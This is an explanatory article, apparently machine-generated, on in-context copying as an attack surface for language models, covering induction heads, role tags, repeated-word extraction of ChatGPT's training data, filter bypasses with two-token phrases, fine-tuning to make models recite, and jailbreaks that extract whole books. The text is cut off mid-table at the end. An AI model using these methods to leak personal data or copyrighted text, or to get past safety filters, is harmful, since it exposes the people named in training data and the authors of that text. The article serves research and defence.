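# In-context copying as an attack surface for language models

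## How language models copy from their context

In-context copying is a language model's tendency to continue patterns in the text it receives. If a surname occurs ten times on a page, the model becomes more likely to write it again. If a prompt contains five questions with one-word answers, the model will usually answer a sixth question in one word. Users depend on this tendency because a model without it could not quote a contract or keep using the variable names in a program it was editing.

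In-context copying is an attack surface, meaning a point at which an outsider can influence a system. Anyone who writes part of a model's input chooses part of the text the model continues. Researchers have used this to make models release training data, comply with requests they would normally refuse, and act on instructions hidden in web pages. Other researchers, who study the computations inside models, have traced much of the copying to components they can locate and switch off. In-context copying is therefore a good test of whether understanding a mechanism helps people defend against its abuse.

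### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Given a sequence of tokens, the model predicts the next one by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so the model's output becomes part of its input.

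Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each position in the text a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

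where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, later layers can read what an early layer wrote there. Copying depends on this.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value at every position. The query at the current position encodes what to match. The key at each position encodes what that position offers for matching, and the value encodes what the head will pass on if the match succeeds. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is a softmax over the match scores:

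$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $t$. The weights always sum to one, even when the head has nothing to match. In that case, much of the weight normally goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

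The other half of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). It multiplies the vector at one position by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (called neurons), and projects the results back into the residual stream. MLPs transform information and retrieve facts learned in training, but they process each position separately, so any copying from earlier text requires attention.

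### The induction circuit

The simplest copying rule is that if B came after A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. A single ordinary attention head cannot implement this rule, because the key at B's position describes B but doesn't show that A came before it. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic first worked out how two heads in different layers can implement it together, using models with two layers of attention and no MLPs.

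Take an invented sequence in which the model has just read "mip" for the second time.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | mip | dor | sen | lat | mip |
| Tag written by the previous-token head | none | mip | dor | sen | lat |

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes the identity of that earlier token into the residual stream. The residual stream at position 2 then encodes both its own token, "dor", and the preceding token, "mip". In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, "mip". Its keys encode the token that preceded each position, so the query matches position 2. The value at position 2 carries "dor", so the head raises the probability of "dor" as the next token.

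The softmax puts most of the weight on position 2 when its score is well above the others. For example, if the scaled score at position 2 is 6 and the score at each of the other four positions is 0, position 2 gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or about 99%. If its score is 2 instead, its weight is about 65%, and the other four positions share the remaining 35%. Once the model has written "dor", that token becomes the current one and the same step finds "sen". By repeating this step, the model can reproduce the whole passage.

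*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the second occurrence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time, and its output must make that token more probable. Because the sequence is random, the model can't use what it learned about language to predict it. This also shows why the circuit is open to abuse. If A was followed by B earlier in the context, the head makes B more probable when A appears again, whether or not the pair makes sense, is true or is harmful.

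Ordinary text seems to be enough to teach it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on web text while varying the batch size, the length of the context and the share of passages in which a pair of tokens recurs. More recurring pairs gave stronger induction heads, and models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them. The number of training tokens at which the heads appeared followed a simple law,

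$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

with $B$ the batch size, $C$ the context length and $T$ a constant. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. A developer who trains on natural text should expect to get copying along with everything else. Preventing it takes deliberate effort and has a price, since in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* a model trained without copying was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens.

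### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task or behaviour from the prompt with no change to the model's weights. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Loss here is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

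Across 34 models, the gap grew suddenly, in most cases between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. It was under 0.15 nats before that window and about 0.4 nats after it, so a model then gave the later token, on a geometric average, roughly one and a half times the probability it gave the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, showed neither change.

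The team also compared the models' predictions on a page of *Harry Potter* before and after the transition. Afterwards, the models predicted the later syllables of "Dursleys" far better, because the name had already appeared. But even with no attacker involved, copying made them worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

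Timing alone proves little, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each key mix in the key from the previous position. This supplies the missing tag within one layer. With the change, one-layer models went through the transition, and deeper models reached it sooner. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, switching off one attention head at a time and measuring the effect. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning.

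The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is much weaker for large models than for small ones. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which ran up to 13 billion parameters, and only about 15 training snapshots of each. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. They also raised the main alternative explanation, that other circuits spanning several layers might form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning.

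Later work supports the narrower claim that attention has to fetch the token being copied, but the fetched information does not turn into a correct prediction by itself. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, each of which had a head with a near-perfect induction score. Switching off the top head hurt copying, but switching off the MLP in the same layer hurt it about as much or more. In the smallest model, the losses were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP.

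Researchers identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, but often describe them with the two-head mechanism found in small models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *some common confusion about induction heads*, objects that this conflates two concepts, and that the mechanism is incomplete even for a two-layer model. Other research partly supports the objection. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produces the same behaviour differently, by copying the position of the earlier occurrence and moving it one step forward. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads use various attention strategies, depending on the context. According to Barez and colleagues, a typical known circuit explains 60–80% of a behaviour, and researchers may be unable to control the behaviour even after locating a mechanism and confirming that it is causal.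 A defence that targets the two-head mechanism could therefore miss a good part of the copying it is meant to stop.

### Copying meanings and copying tasks

Attackers usually need a model to continue in the same manner as earlier text rather than repeat a string exactly, and models do both. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the strict test on random tokens and also match text more loosely. One attended to the matching word in another language during translation. For another, the prompt contained lines that each paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a code number. That head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, often skipping lines that only shared a word.

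One reason to expect this is that the softmax spreads the weight over more positions when match scores are lower, as the invented example showed. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend evidence from long matches, short matches and no match, much as older statistical language models did. Exact copying is the limiting case in which the attention scores are very large.

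*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes two sets of attention heads in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads copy the next token. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where the model tends to store the whole word's meaning, and copy that meaning. To find concept heads, the researchers transplanted each head's output from a prompt containing a repeated word into one without the repetition, and checked whether the word's second token became more probable. A head that makes a token two steps ahead more probable is probably carrying information about more than one token.

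Feucht and colleagues separated the two routes by ablation. With its token heads switched off, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words in a list. With its concept heads switched off, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy verbatim. It could copy ordinary English words in either case, because both routes can handle them. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. The separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9b, the model with the least training of the four. Even so, the result matters for defence, because a model that can no longer copy verbatim may still pass on the meaning of an attacker's text.

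Another mechanism lets models pick up whole tasks from demonstrations. A demonstration, or shot, is an example in the prompt, usually a question with its answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models ten demonstrations of a simple task, such as producing antonyms, and recorded the average output of a few attention heads. The sum of those outputs is a function vector. When the team added this vector to the residual stream on a prompt with no demonstrations, the model often performed the task. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions the model could answer with demonstrations, so they measure how much of the demonstrations' effect the vector reproduces.

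The heads that build this vector appear to matter more for learning from demonstrations than induction heads do. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two groups in twelve models. They ablated each group while leaving the top heads of the other intact, because some heads score highly on both measures. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads reduced it far more, and the difference grew with model size.

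Much of the conflict with the earlier work arises because Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten demonstrations, while Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss fell over the course of ordinary text. On the loss measure, induction heads again mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the twelve models, though less clearly in the larger ones. Many function-vector heads behaved as induction heads early in training and changed later, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. Their largest models had 7 billion parameters, so applying the finding to current systems is an extrapolation. If it holds, an attack that repeats a single word and an attack that supplies hundreds of examples rely on different mechanisms, and a single fix is unlikely to stop both.

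Models also differ in how readily they copy when copying gives the wrong answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts that define invented word endings for size and number, show three of the four combinations, and ask for the missing one. Applying the definitions gives a different answer from reusing the ending of the closest example. Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one and three fell between. Model size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3, at 1.7 billion parameters, applied the definitions. In the training run that the team sampled most closely, the model followed the closest example for the first few hundred billion tokens, and its accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion.

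### Role tags and safety training

The attention formula does not record who wrote a token. A chat product has to keep its developer's instructions apart from a user's question and from a web page the model has fetched, but the model receives all of it as one stream. Special tokens called role tags mark whether each stretch of text comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, and the fixed layout they form is called the chat template. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe what each tag is meant to convey. Text under the user tag comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a reply. Text under the assistant tag is the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue. The model should use text under the tool tag as material but never follow instructions in it.

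*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, user, conversation history, and tool output. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked role. This is difficult because whether a message is an instruction or just data depends on the conversation. The same email can be harmless content in one conversation and amount to a request to send out confidential files in another.

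A model must be trained to act on the tags. After pretraining, it only continues text. Developers then train it on conversations laid out in the chat template, and use human or automated ratings to reward helpful answers and refusals of harmful requests. Teaching it to rank the roles usually takes dedicated training, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes. But according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a model also learns to associate system and user tags with authority from ordinary conversation data, even if developers don't intend to teach it, because the assistant goes on to follow most of the text in those roles.

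Refusing requests and prioritizing higher-ranked instructions are therefore learned tendencies. They are stored in the same weights as copying and compete with it to determine the next token. Safety training leaves copying in place because users need it. Role tags are not a hard barrier either. Ye and colleagues found that when a passage's style suggests one role and its tag another, the model's internal representation mostly follows the style.

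### Who controls the copied text

An attacker can reach the context from three positions. The most direct is the position of the user, who writes the prompt and can fill it with a repeated word or an invented record of an assistant complying with harmful requests. An attacker in this position targets the developer's safety rules or training data.

A third party can write a web page, email or file that the model later reads. The likely victim is then the user who asked for a summary of that document. The attacker usually controls only a small part of the context, with the lowest rank, but needs no access to the user's account and can reach everyone whose assistant opens the document.

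In the last position, the attacker supplies the examples. Many applications automatically insert examples from a public dataset, a store of past cases or an agent's memory of earlier tasks, so someone who can add entries to that source can steer later answers. A malicious example may contain only a question and a wrong or harmful answer, with no instruction, so a filter that screens for commands would miss it. The positions can overlap, as when one user of a shared agent plants a memory that the agent later retrieves for another user.

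The role of copying also varies between attacks. When a prompt repeats one word enough times, copying breaks down and the model may output training data instead of the word. When a prompt contains hundreds of fake examples of compliance, copying keeps working and overrides the model's refusals. In prompt injection and example poisoning, copying carries an attacker's text into an answer or action that someone else requested.

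## Extracting training data by repeating a word

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was preparing attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt told it to repeat a word several times. His team didn't know what they had found until 31 July, when they compared the output with The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, and found long passages in both. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and, as they recount in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, waited the customary 90 days before publishing on 28 November.

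Other people had nearly discovered the attack, but they thought the models were making up the output. Engineers at Dropbox found in April 2023 that repeated strings of characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and hallucinate, and several independent researchers ran into the same failure as Nasr in early August.

The paper that followed, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), measures extractable memorisation. A string $x$ from the training data is extractably memorised if someone without access to that data can construct a prompt $p$ that makes the model produce it, written $\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$. An easier test, for discoverable memorisation, is to prompt the model with the true opening of a training document and check whether it continues correctly. Developers can run that test on their own models,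 but outsiders usually can't, because companies keep their training data secret.

### Why ordinary extraction failed

The usual way to extract training data was to give a model a random five-token snippet from Wikipedia, let it continue, and repeat this on a huge scale. It worked well on models without chat training. Across nine open models, between 0.09% and 1.4% of the tokens they produced belonged to memorised passages.

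The method nearly failed on gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Only 0.02% of 50 million tokens belonged to memorised passages. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations.

The chat template explains part of the gap. It puts the snippet under the user tag, and the model starts writing only after the assistant tag, so the snippet is no longer a document for the model to continue. In one trial the model repeated the five tokens as asked and then offered its help. Safety training explains another part, since it teaches models to avoid reciting their training data. When the team supplied the opening of a passage about the BBC, the model replied that the information was incomplete, although later tests showed it had memorised the passage.

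Nasr and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the chat model's rate was only 0.02% because it had memorised very little. They extracted some of its training data by other means, then prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest strings. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the instruct model completed 75% of the same strings. A developer relying on the standard test would have concluded that the chat model was safe.

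### What endless repetition did

When asked to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever, the chat model did so several hundred times and then produced unrelated text, a failure known as repeated-token divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but some of it matched web pages word for word. The model emitted memorised text about 150 times as often as under ordinary extraction, and three times as often as its instruct counterpart. The researchers interpret this as the model dropping its conversational role and going back to simply continuing text.

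To prove that the text came from training data, they searched for it in a 9-terabyte corpus of mostly web text. They built this corpus by merging four large public datasets, because OpenAI does not publish its training set.

Reading through nine terabytes for every output would take far too long, so they built a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, so any string in the text starts one of its suffixes. The array lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For "banana" the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. A program looking for "nan" starts near the middle, at "anana", and moves to the later half because "nan" comes after it. It tries "na", moves later again, and finds "nan" at the start of "nana". Each comparison halves what is left to search, so about 43 comparisons are enough for nine trillion characters. The index took up 45 terabytes, and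 building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

The team counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, appeared verbatim in the corpus. To choose this threshold, they checked news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no article shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the datasets, and they doubled that number to be safe. They also discarded low-variety output such as lists of numbers.

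The reported totals are a lower bound on how much training data the model revealed. OpenAI's training set certainly includes documents that the corpus lacks, and the method misses any passage with one altered word in every few lines. To see how much they were missing, the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 on the web, nearly verbatim, while the corpus contained only 70.

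An attacker without such a corpus has more trouble separating memorised text from nonsense. Nasr and colleagues ranked outputs by how predictable they were to the model, relative to how far ordinary compression software could shrink them. Even with the strictest cut-off, a web search confirmed only about 30% of the selected outputs as memorised. They call this high precision, which seems too generous, though it would be enough for an attacker looking for email addresses.

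### What the attack recovered

The 2023 paper reports extracting more than 10,000 unique memorised examples with about $200 of queries. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same budget in its results, though its introduction still gives "more than 10,000". The longest example, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred exceeded 1,000. The extracted text also included complete poems, computer code, the abstract of a *Nature* paper and an exact bitcoin address.

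The 2023 team found memorised personal data in 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs it screened. It searched for phone numbers, email and physical addresses, social media handles, names and birthdays, then looked up each hit in the corpus to exclude details the model had made up. The 2025 version gives a lower figure, 9.5%, because it counts only phone numbers and email addresses. Both figures come from attacks, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT leaked personal details in normal use.

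It is uncertain how much more an attacker with more money could have extracted. Over 93% of the memorised strings appeared only once, which suggests that many more remained to be found. The Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of items seen only once to predict how often new ones will appear, suggested a total of at least 1.5 million unique 50-token sequences. The researchers thought this was far too low. They estimated that if ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-J, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or around a gigabyte of text, but this is a guess based on one much smaller model.

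### Only some words worked

The choice of word made a large difference. The most productive word in the team's tests yielded over 164 times as much memorised text as the least productive. Some words rarely made the model diverge, and others made it diverge into text that contained little training data.

Every word that worked was a single token. When the word had several tokens, the model either kept repeating it correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive.

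Nasr and colleagues measured how likely the instruct model was to repeat a word once more after a given number of repeats. They used this model because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for the chat model. For single-token words, the probability fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats, but for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% even after several thousand.

This result is odd if copying works by matching and repeating, because a single repeated token should be the easiest pattern to continue. It suggests that the fault lies in how the model processes a run of identical tokens, not in the length of the task or a learned tendency to avoid repetitive tasks. The team had no explanation, but suspected that the model processes a long run of one token as if it were the start of a new document.

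### Divergence is not leakage

The repeated word often makes a vulnerable model stop copying. A separate, rare effect is that it leads the model to output memorised text.

All 12 open models the team tested diverged, but at very different rates. Pythia 1.4B diverged 85.3% of the time, and OPT 1.3B, which is about the same size, 32.3%. But the two Pythia models tested diverged into memorised text in fewer than 0.05% of cases, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in fewer than 0.14%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs came from memorised passages. The team traced these passages to 23 documents at a cost of $113. The attack failed on GPT-4.

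The open models had memorised training data that could leak. Under ordinary extraction, about half a percent of the tokens from Pythia 6.9B belonged to memorised passages. So a model can memorise a good deal, diverge often, and still reveal almost nothing when attacked with a repeated word. Leakage must also depend on what the model writes after it stops copying, and *Retracing the Past* (2025) connects leakage with sudden rises in the model's uncertainty about the next token.

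It is still unclear why the chat model leaked so much more than the others. Nasr and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained it on the same data many times, as developers often do to get better performance from a small, cheap model. In separate models trained on repeated data, they found that more passes made more of the data extractable. If they are right about ChatGPT, its exposure came largely from a training decision unrelated to repeated words.

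### The patch and its gaps

OpenAI responded by blocking the request. ChatGPT refused the request when reporters tried the attack around the time of publication, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. In December 2023, ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*.

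OpenAI's filter rejected prompts that repeated a single token, in line with the 2023 finding that the attack worked only with single-token words. In January 2024, Breitenbach, Wood and their colleagues at Dropbox got past the filter by repeating certain two-token phrases (*Bye Bye Bye*, 2024). Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverged into text that closely matched published sources. The team reported this on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI had widened the filter to cover longer repeated phrases.

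Their result qualifies two of the earlier findings by showing that single tokens are not the only trigger and that GPT-4 was not immune. However, it is weaker evidence of leakage than the original result. The GPT-3.5 output matched a software manual in four sentences, with 11 to 43 identical tokens in each, a looser standard than the original's 50 in a row. GPT-4 produced a passage from the Bible, one of the easiest texts to memorise. The passage, from Genesis, was close to one modern translation but not identical, and GPT-4 did not produce it every time.

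Nasr's team predicted this kind of problem in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. They distinguish an exploit, which is a particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. Here the exploit is repeating a word, and the vulnerability is that the model memorises training data and can be made to diverge. A filter that looks for repeated words blocks the exploit but doesn't fix the vulnerability. They compare such a filter to a firewall that protects a database by rejecting any message containing "drop table", when an attacker can get the same result with other commands.

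Reducing memorisation itself is harder. Because models memorise repeated text more readily, the team compared versions of Pythia trained with and without duplicate documents. The estimated total of extractable text was only slightly lower in the versions trained without duplicates, and the share of output that was memorised was higher. The team blames the developers' coarse method of removing duplicates.

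After the first patch, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tested a range of commercial AI applications and found one still open to the repeated-token attack. Filters that screen requests also have a more general weakness, because disguised prompts can get past them. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) used such prompts to extract copyrighted text from Google's Gemini, reaching 89–94% similarity on children's books.

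### Fine-tuning the model to recite

The 2025 version of the paper adds a stronger attack that needs no repetition. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. Nasr and colleagues used this service to train chat models on 1,000 examples in which the assistant continues a given text, so that the models would go back to completing documents. One version used examples from The Pile, and another used strings that the repeated-word attack had already extracted.

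They then gave each model 1,000 random snippets from Wikipedia and counted memorised tokens, leaving out any text from the fine-tuning examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on The Pile | Fine-tuned on extracted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The starting figure for GPT-3.5 differs from the earlier 0.02% because it comes from a much smaller sample. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. It was cheaper than the repeated-word attack, had a higher yield, and worked on a model that had resisted repetition. The Llama 2 row suggests that even fine-tuning misses much of the extractable training data, because the version of that model without safety training had a rate of 4.11%.

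Fine-tuning also lets the attacker choose a target. The attacker can't control what the model produces after divergence, but a fine-tuned model can continue a particular document from its opening. Given the openings of strings that the team knew GPT-3.5 had memorised, the fine-tuned model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of them. For excerpts from published books, the rate was about 4%, and about 6% for GPT-4. These rates for books are also lower bounds, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the books were in the training data.

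Chat training had made the memorised text hard to extract without erasing it, and $3 of further training undid much of that protection. Neither a perfect filter for repeated words nor a repair to the copying mechanism would have prevented this.

### Whole books from production models

By 2025 researchers were extracting far longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team had to use a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get past safety training.

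Their measure is stricter than the 50-token test. It counts only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appear in the same order as in the book, and divides their total length by the length of the book. The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
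| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The team tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table should not be read as a ranking. GPT-4.1 stopped complying at the end of the first chapter, so its result is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. This book is also atypical. The team mostly picked titles that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by an open model, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the method failed at the first step, as expected.

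In this attack, the model continues the text it is given, so copying does not have to break down as it does in the repeated-word attack. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the method on 9 September 2025. When they tried it again on 9 December, it still worked on some of the systems.

Studies using fine-tuning have continued to claim more extraction, though some of these claims are disputed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data, and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

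In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the percentages. Cooper, who co-authored both Nasr papers and the book study, points out that the percentages count any match of five words or more. The team sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt, so they looked for these short matches in roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries could also pass on some of the book's wording. Cooper published the critique because people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the figures.

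The paper's breakdown mostly supports Cooper. When the models had been fine-tuned on a different author, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in passages of 50 words or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so these long passages made up roughly 3% of a book. There were striking exceptions, most notably *Coraline*, where long passages in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of the book.

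Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the short matches are more than chance. Unrelated books scored far lower, and so did a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories, whose prompts contained the same summaries. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a model trained on real novels may write more like a novelist and so produce more stock phrases. A better test would be to run the same procedure on a book published after the models were trained.

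Their experiment with Llama 3.1 405B is more useful for judging defences, because Meta released versions of the model from before and after chat training. The version from before chat training reproduced much of the test books, while the chat-trained version reproduced almost nothing. After the chat-trained version was fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels, it again reproduced most of the memorised text by other authors.

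## Why long repetition breaks the model

Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token resets the model, as if a new document had begun. Their idea comes from how developers build training sequences, joining several documents with a special end-of-text token between them. The text before that token doesn't help predict the text after it, so the model learns to disregard everything earlier. A user who could type the token might make a chatbot ignore the preceding conversation, but OpenAI does not accept it in users' input. A long run of one ordinary token could have the same effect without requiring the special token.

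Nasr's team looked for evidence in LLaMA 7B, whose counterpart to the end-of-text token is a beginning-of-sequence token that comes before the first word. The team filled prompts with one repeated token and compared the last layer's query vector at each position with the one at the beginning-of-sequence token. The vectors quickly became similar as the run grew longer, which did not happen in ordinary text that the model had generated. Similar vectors in the last layer should lead to similar predictions, so after enough repeats the model would choose its next token much as if nothing had come before.

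This experiment shows the result of the process but not how it happens. It also covers only part of the failure, because LLaMA 7B stopped repeating but did not output any training data.

### What attention sinks do

A later explanation is that attention sinks cause the reset. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on very long texts. To save memory, they kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. Llama-2-13B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was then 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the position of the tokens mattered far more than their content.

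Xiao and colleagues attribute the heavy attention on the first token to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. Training can easily direct the surplus weight to the first token because every later position can attend to it.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a token that takes so much attention doesn't distort the head's output. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so it gets high match scores. But its value vector is very short, so the head adds little to the residual stream when it attends there.

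Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one. No sinks formed, which supports the softmax explanation. They found sinks in models with ordinary attention, even one with 14 million parameters, and chat training had little effect on sinks in most of the models they compared.

Researchers still disagree about what else sinks do. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and describes the idea that sinks absorb surplus attention weight as widely discussed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts this idea with a proposal that models use the sink to store information for later layers.

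A token can become a sink because of its identity or its position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, moved the beginning-of-sequence token to the 16th position in three models and counted the heads in which a position received, on average, more than 30% of the attention it could get. The moved token reached that level in 43–76% of heads. The ordinary token that replaced it at the start did so in about 90% of heads in two Llama models, but in only 17% in Mistral 7B. A model therefore has some way of detecting the first position even when an ordinary token occupies it, and long repetition disrupts that detection.

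### A circuit for finding the first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama 2 7B recognises the first token and why repetition disrupts this. Recognising the first token is difficult because Llama models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which leaves no information about position in a token's value vector.

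The first attention layer solves this with heads that give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it must put all its attention weight on itself. The head's output there is the token's own value vector, while at later positions it is a mixture of several tokens' value vectors. This difference is clear enough that a single neuron in the next MLP perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

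In the next layer, two MLP neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's residual stream. Later layers then attend heavily to the enlarged vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that attention sinks consistently appear in the layers after the enlargement begins. An intervention at that stage weakened the sink but did not remove it, so the enlargement may not be the whole cause.

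A long run of one token triggers the same circuit. All the copies have the same value vector in the first layer, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. A head that spreads its attention over a thousand copies of "poem" therefore produces the same output as it would if it could attend only to a single "poem". The first layer then marks the copies as first tokens, the sink neurons enlarge them, and later layers give them the attention they normally give to the start of the text.

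When the researchers set the sink neurons' output to zero, the vectors of the beginning-of-sequence token and the repeated tokens both shrank, so the same few neurons enlarge both. They found sink neurons in four models, though the number of repeats required to produce a sink varied widely between models.

| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons identified |
|---|---|---|
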